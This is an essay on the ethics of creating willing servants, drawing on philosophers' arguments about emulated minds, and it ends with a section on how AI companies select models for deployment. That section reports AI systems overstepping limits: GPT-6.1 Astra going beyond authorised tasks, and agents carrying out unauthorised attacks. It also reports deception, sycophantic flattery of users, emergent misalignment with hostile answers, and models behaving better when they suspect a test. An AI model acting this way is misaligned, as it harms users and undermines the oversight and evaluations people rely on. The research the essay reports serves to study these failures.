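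Embryo selection offers modest gains in intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, or 0.17 standard deviations. Better genetic scores have probably raised that figure since. Copying the best of a million adults would yield a worker 4.9 standard deviations above the mean in whatever the trials measure. Parents who select embryos also hope their child will grow up to make her own choices, whereas an employer may select an adult because of the choices she has already made.

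### Petersen's defence of willing servants

The fullest defence of creating people who willingly serve comes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build any kind of person from flesh or metal. One button makes a child from two people's DNA, which is little different from in vitro fertilisation. Another makes a person who enjoys mathematics more than most people do. The next makes someone who most enjoys helping others, and the last makes someone who loves doing laundry. Petersen challenges the reader to find the button it would be wrong to press.

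Petersen's main argument uses duplicates. Over millions of years, natural selection might produce people who love helping others above all else, and nobody would consider them unfree or think it wrong to have such children. The Person-o-Matic could build an exact duplicate of one of them today. If the duplicate were less free than the evolved person, freedom would have to depend on where somebody came from, even between two people who are identical inside, and Petersen finds that hard to believe. He also gives the example of Labradors, which want to fetch and benefit from fetching even though people bred them to do it.

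Petersen answers the objection that a life of laundry is a poor one by arguing that nobody is worse off for living it. If the machine had made a sculptor instead, the launderer would never have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Petersen grants that anyone who can make only one of the two should perhaps make the sculptor, but argues that making both adds another worthwhile life to the world.

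Petersen's defence has limits that would matter to employers of emulations. He thinks it would be wrong to make the launderer continue if she ever reasons herself out of her love of laundry, or to design people who crave tasks that are dangerous to them. Hanson expects one-day spurs to do most of the work. If ending a copy is a death, choosing somebody who welcomes it looks much like designing somebody who craves danger. Petersen's argument would then justify creating the long-lived managers but not most of their staff, unless Shulman's volunteers are right that ending is no worse than forgetting a day. Petersen admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about his conclusion.

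### Self-respect and room to change

Schwitzgebel and Garza argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that people who create a being with human-like moral standing probably owe it more than they owe a stranger. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they discuss a joke from Douglas Adams's novels in which a talking cow recommends its own rump to diners and is hurt when one of them orders a salad. The cow consents and is perfectly happy, but they argue that something is still wrong because it considers its life less important than a stranger's dinner. Its makers are to blame for this, not the cow. They conclude that a being with human-like standing should have a proper appreciation of its own worth.

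A second case, which involves no master, begins with Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to want only to dive into the Sun and send back data. It dies in ecstasy. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets people with other values and eventually chooses the same mission. By launch day the two may think and feel alike, but Schwitzgebel and Garza believe that Second Probe's choice is more its own because it had time to consider alternatives. They would require makers to give any such being an extended opportunity to explore and change its values.

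This directly contradicts Petersen's claim about duplicates, and neither side has a decisive argument. Someone who thinks only a person's present state matters will see no difference between the probes, but we usually care about the history of a choice. A nun who took her vows after years of doubt seems freer than one whose convent raised her from birth, even if they now pray with equal conviction.

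Schwitzgebel's later paper, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), sets history aside and considers only the result. It describes a custodian at his university who has cleaned the student cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s. The custodian likes the work, spends his evenings reading, and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect here, because the custodian took the job for his own reasons and would leave if conditions turned bad. Schwitzgebel argues that a person with self-respect must be ready to refuse and, if treated badly enough, to rebel. A person who can be relied on never to do so lacks something she ought to have.

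Hanson's ambitious workers meet that standard, but Caplan's do not, because their owners would have picked them for never revolting. Schwitzgebel concedes that his argument will not persuade classical utilitarians, who would see a great deal of pleasure and very little pain in a world full of delighted servants. He also allows exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as a threat to all of humanity.

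### Bales's argument from autonomy

Self-respect is one part of *autonomy*, or governing oneself. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy in two ways, even if they enjoyed their work, never had to do anything immoral, could leave whenever they liked, and had no earlier desires to overwrite.

One concern about willing servants is that their desires are *derivative*. The servant wants to vacuum only because somebody else wants a clean floor, and stops wanting to if that person changes his mind. Bales compares her to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites only his friends. The wife has some wishes of her own, but the servant has none.

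The other is the origin of those desires. All of us have desires we did not choose, but usually nobody gave them to us in order to use us. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easy-going scholar, until she is as industrious as her colleague Ann. Ann and Beth now think alike, but Beth's drive is part of the dean's plan for her. Bales thinks that makers who shape a person's desires to serve the makers' own interests treat her as a tool, and so fail to respect her as somebody who can run her own life.

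Bales also rejects the reply that nobody is worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. The child may be glad to be alive, yet the couple have plainly done wrong. The example is persuasive, and it shows that "the child would not otherwise exist" is not a complete defence. But it shows less than Bales needs, since Kavka's child will presumably hate being a slave, while Bales's servants love their work.

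### Willingness found in a real person

All these philosophers discuss designed minds. An employer of emulations might instead find a willing person and copy her, which changes the force of some objections but not others.

| Objection | A mind designed to serve | A willing person, found and copied |
|---|---|---|
| Her makers gave her desires that suit them (Bales) | Applies | Does not apply to the original, who had these desires before any employer wanted them |
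| All her desires derive from someone else's (Bales) | Applies if she wants nothing else | Seldom applies, since almost everyone wants other things too |
| She never had a chance to try other values (Schwitzgebel and Garza) | Applies | Applies only after copying, if the operator keeps resetting her |
| She undervalues herself (Schwitzgebel) | Applies | Applies if she does |

Another critic, Bartek Chomanski, in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), objects that makers of obedient servants are being manipulative. This objection is also much weaker against an employer who copies a mind without changing it. If Schwitzgebel's custodian agreed to a scan and his copies went on cleaning cafeterias on the same terms, with their evenings free, it is hard to see whom the employer would have wronged.

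The details of Hanson's and Shulman's schemes make the case less comfortable. An operator who restarts a willing worker from the same saved state every morning never lets her outgrow her willingness. A million one-day copies add up to more than 2,700 years of work by someone who is always at the same point in her life. The original reflected at length, as Second Probe did, but if a copy begins to have doubts, the operator ends it and runs another. Tweaks would also bring back the objections to design, since an employer who edited out a fairly willing person's remaining reluctance would be doing what the dean did to Beth.

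A person may also be willing for unhealthy reasons. Some people defer to everyone because they are generous or easily contented, and others because somebody beat or belittled them for years. A trial that measured only output and the cost of supervision would not distinguish between the two groups. An employer looking for the most compliant person in ten billion could well pick someone who had been abused, and every copy of her would remember the abuse. A designed servant might be better off in this respect, because making her willing would not require abusing her.

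It could also become harder to distinguish finding willing workers from making them. If the families of popular originals earned royalties, some parents would raise their children to be compliant in the hope of selling the scan. Employers could truthfully say that they had only copied the people they found, even though demand for compliant workers had influenced how those people were raised.

On balance, choosing a real person who is already willing to serve answers the objections about where the willingness came from. Those are the weaker objections when an employer is content with ordinary willing workers. But this choice doesn't help a person who values herself too little, and employers in the market Caplan describes would specifically look for such people.

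### Consent when one person can fill every job

Copying also weakens the usual reason for trusting consent. If one person in ten million would accept terms that everyone else refuses, a population of eight billion has about 800 such people. Today they could fill only 800 jobs, so an employer who needed more workers would have to offer better terms. Other people's refusal thus helps protect even those who would accept the worse terms. Once employers can copy the 800, they no longer need anyone else to agree.

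In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They do not think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motives, but they want creators to make minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and to avoid making miserable minds even if those minds would approve.

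The second requirement is more useful here. A mind chosen for compliance will probably approve of almost anything, including its own creation, so a regulator can learn little from its approval. Misery is harder to dismiss, but someone would have to look for it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child-protection services for minds inside private computers. The inspector could be a digital mind that examines everything, reports only whether it found a crime, and then erases its memory of the rest.

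They also propose that two minds with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, however they came to exist. A servant copied from a willing person and one designed to be willing would then have equal claims to good treatment, even if designing a servant was morally worse than copying one. The law might still limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to discourage people from manufacturing voters.

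Bostrom and Shulman offer these ideas tentatively. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply on LessWrong, criticizes them as too conservative and too closely modelled on human rights. Bales raises a similar worry about his own argument, that autonomy may matter to humans for reasons that would not apply to an artificial mind. Neither doubt applies strongly to emulations, because they would have human minds and needs.

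Petersen's defence depends on whether a servant's desires would survive careful reflection. Emulation would allow a test of this that no employer can run today. An operator could give a hundred copies of a proposed template ten subjective years each, with an income, other careers to try and no penalty for refusing, and then ask whether they still wanted the job. At a thousand times human speed, this would take less than four days. If ninety still wanted it, the consent of later copies would deserve a good deal of trust. If only ten did, an employer who kept copying the original template would know that most of the copies would refuse the job if given time to reflect.

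An honest employer might run that test voluntarily but would gain no competitive advantage from it, and a dishonest one could search for templates who pass because they have lost the ability to want anything else. The law would therefore also need minimum terms that no copy could waive, such as a right to stop work without being deleted. A copy's signature would be weak evidence of consent because she would depend on her employer for the hardware she runs on, much as women in Sweden who signed depended on the institution for their release. A regulator could set the minimum terms by asking a random sample of people, most of whom no employer would ever copy, what they would accept for themselves.

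## How AI models are selected for deployment

AI companies already do something close to what Hanson and Caplan imagine. They prepare versions of a chatbot, test them, release one and run it for millions of people at once. The comparison with emulations is loose because these systems aren't scans of people, but we can still see which traits real owners reward when they decide what to copy.

### From checkpoints to a release

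A large language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next words in a huge collection of human writing. They save the numbers at intervals during training. Each saved version, or *checkpoint*, is a file that they can copy, run or train further, like a template.

Checkpoints from the same training run can behave quite differently, so someone has to choose one. For example, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to write more warmly. They used the checkpoint from the end of the second pass through the training conversations because warmth rose little after that.

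OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company prepared updates to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Staff took a model that had already learned to predict text and trained it on good answers written by people or by other models. Then they used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Staff tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one candidate and put it through four kinds of check.

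| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Nearest counterpart for an emulated worker |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance in mathematics, coding and conversation, and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Work sample |
| Spot checks | How the model behaves when experienced staff talk to it | Interview |
| Safety evaluations | Help given to malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide | Integrity test |
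| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Job tryout |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but in early 2025 they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and false statements, mainly to track progress. It tested instruction-following extensively, including whether the model obeyed the right instruction when two conflicted.

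Choosing among finished candidates probably matters less than how they are scored during training. If a developer compared five candidates that varied at random, the best would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, whereas the best of Hanson's ten billion people is 6.4 above. To get a bigger change, the developer has to change what training rewards.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

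On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Hanson's operators would face the same difficulty with their thousand useful tweaks. They could test each tweak alone, but a thousand tweaks form about half a million pairs, and a harmless pair might still cause problems when combined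 with a third tweak.

Offline evaluations looked good and most of the signals from the A/B test were favourable, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. Its published guide to model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

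Experiments suggest that the favourable ratings were systematic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Forum members may be harsher than a friend, but the researchers found a similar gap on general requests for advice.

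Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who used the flattering model were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that chose between these two models by user ratings would release the flattering one.

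Users can also become attached to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people protested that it soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. They were not simply defending the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months before. Their reaction fits Hanson's expectation that customers will prefer a clan they know. It also shows the limits of giving everyone the same personality. OpenAI had acknowledged those limits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

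### The Astra model that did not ask permission

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

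The same model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI calls the tendency to give up "model laziness". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes as one between persistence and staying within authorised limits. Hanson lists grit among the winning traits, while Caplan's owners look for readiness to accept limits. OpenAI, the owner in this case, gave up some persistence for control, at least for now.

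OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for Caplan, but the company had other reasons to be careful. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions an approaching Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general wanted a court to stop new releases without outside safety checks. A firm under less scrutiny might have launched the model. Also, not every model on the market had passed a strict test of obedience. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

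### Training one habit and changing others

Training can have side effects much like the correlated responses that animal breeders see. In a study that *Nature* published in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study says that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*, and Nature Asia says they also found it in other models, including one from Alibaba.

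Training a model on bad advice can make it broadly harmful, just as training it on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers had this effect. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

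Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity into about two million patterns. They found one pattern that was active in every misaligned version, and called it a "toxic persona" because it was also active on text about nasty characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, the model had already learned from human writing what a malicious character is like, and training it to give bad answers in one narrow area made it act like that character more generally.

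Other researchers doubt that anything so general is happening. Before any harmful training, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how closely a model's internal response to each of 822 test prompts resembled its response to the harmful training data. Prompts with a closer resemblance tended to get more harmful answers after training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance (the opposite of resemblance) and harmfulness was −0.73. The researchers averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts single answers less well.

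Li and colleagues also converted the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping the content. This cut misalignment by about half on average. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more harmful. At least in these models, engineers therefore could not expect a single internal change to fix bad character in every case.

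It is also hard to teach a model only the narrow fault. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several training schedules, hoping to teach a model to give risky financial advice without making it harmful elsewhere. None made a meaningful difference. They cite earlier work which found that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than in one field only.

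Repair may be easier, though the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to undo the effects of training on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a large improvement after just 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of this rapid improvement disappeared. They tested only one base model, so their result doesn't refute the other findings, but it is a reason to check them for similar flaws.

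These experiments bear on whether anyone can change one trait without altering the rest of a mind. In language models, a small, crude change often affects other traits too, which supports Hanson's doubts about stripping minds down. However, the developers in these studies could see the damage and train much of it away, so Alexander's gradual editing remains possible for an operator who tests widely enough. Neither result transfers directly to a brain, whose parts may be more or less separable than a language model's.

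Training a model to have a pleasant manner can also make it less accurate, which matters more directly to an employer. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the answers in 1,617 conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five models on them. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35% on questions about facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, and the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Training two of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations did little harm and sometimes reduced errors.

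Standard tests would not have revealed most of this, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test. Supervisors rating an agreeable employee might likewise overlook times when the employee should have contradicted someone.

### Behaviour during tests

Developers also have to worry that a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. The best models did far better than chance, though not quite as well as people. The same year, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models were less likely to act covertly when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

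Hanson expects the suspicion of being tested to keep emulations loyal, because an operator could stage tests throughout their working lives. For an AI developer, this suspicion is mostly a problem. The developer tests a model before release, but millions of users then send it requests that often look nothing like a test. If the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the tests will make it look safer than it is. An employer who chose a template after a short trial and then copied it widely would have the same problem.

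### How similar the released models are

Selection might also leave an economy with very similar workers, even if rival suppliers provided them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two models produced identical mottos.

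Much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared its similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which average about 0.1. Answers that express different ideas in response to the same request score about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains when the comparison is with answers to the same request.

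When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the models may be no less original than their users. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. More imaginative instructions cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. An employer with many copies of one mind could likewise get some variety by giving each copy different instructions.

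For an employer, it matters more whether models make the same mistakes than whether they use the same metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guesses. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest, for people as well as models.

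Kim and colleagues found that accurate models made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones, even when different companies had built them, which is a greater concern for anyone who relies on several suppliers. They also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if the firms ranked people at random. Some of those rejected were presumably unqualified, but any good candidate whom the models undervalued would have had few other places to apply.

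In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one. The earlier formula for correlated errors predicts this when the correlation is high.

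Emulations of different people might share fewer errors than different language models do, because two people have separate childhoods, teachers and jobs, while language models learn from much the same text. The calculation in which a second clan removed much of the shared error assumed a correlation of only 0.1 between clans. If all clans had passed the same tests and taken the same training courses, the correlation could be higher, and a hospital that hired from two of them would get less protection than the calculation implies.

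Large numbers of AI agents can also misbehave at once. Asianet Newsable reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026.

### Where the comparison fails, and which forecast it favours

The employers Hanson and Caplan describe would look for someone who already had the right character. An AI developer instead trains a model to have that character, and can try again if the result is poor. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model of GPT-6.1 Astra and give it more reinforcement learning. An employer who found a brilliant template too wilful could not retrain it in this way unless tweaks to emulated minds became far more powerful than Hanson expects. If AI models have interests of their own, the objections to designing willing servants apply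 more directly to them than to copies of a person who was already willing.

Developers and users also want different things, whereas the employer in the earlier examples both chose the worker and received the work. The flattering GPT-4o pleased many of its users but broke its developer's rules. Astra might have pleased customers who wanted a job finished without interruptions. "Docile" therefore doesn't fully describe what a market selects, because a system that does what its user wants may break its owner's rules. A clan that sold medical advice to the public would have the same problem if patients preferred a doctor who agreed with them.

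Despite those differences, the cases most resemble Caplan's forecast in what owners say they want. Developers own their models, pay them no wages and release them only if they stay within authorised limits. But developers also want ability, so they do not simply choose the most submissive system. They compete on coding, mathematics and long, difficult tasks, the sort of abilities Hanson emphasises, and when a capable model oversteps its limits, they keep working on it instead of settling for a weaker one. In this they resemble the owner in the earlier calculation, who preferred fairly compliant workers to robot-like ones.

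The developers' methods are closer to those Bostrom and Alexander describe. They adjust a system's inclinations until it seems to want to help, then adjust them again if they or their customers are disappointed. They can do this because they own the systems. If emulations controlled their own files, nobody could hold back a difficult one for retraining, and the record of AI companies would be a poor guide to which clans would prosper.
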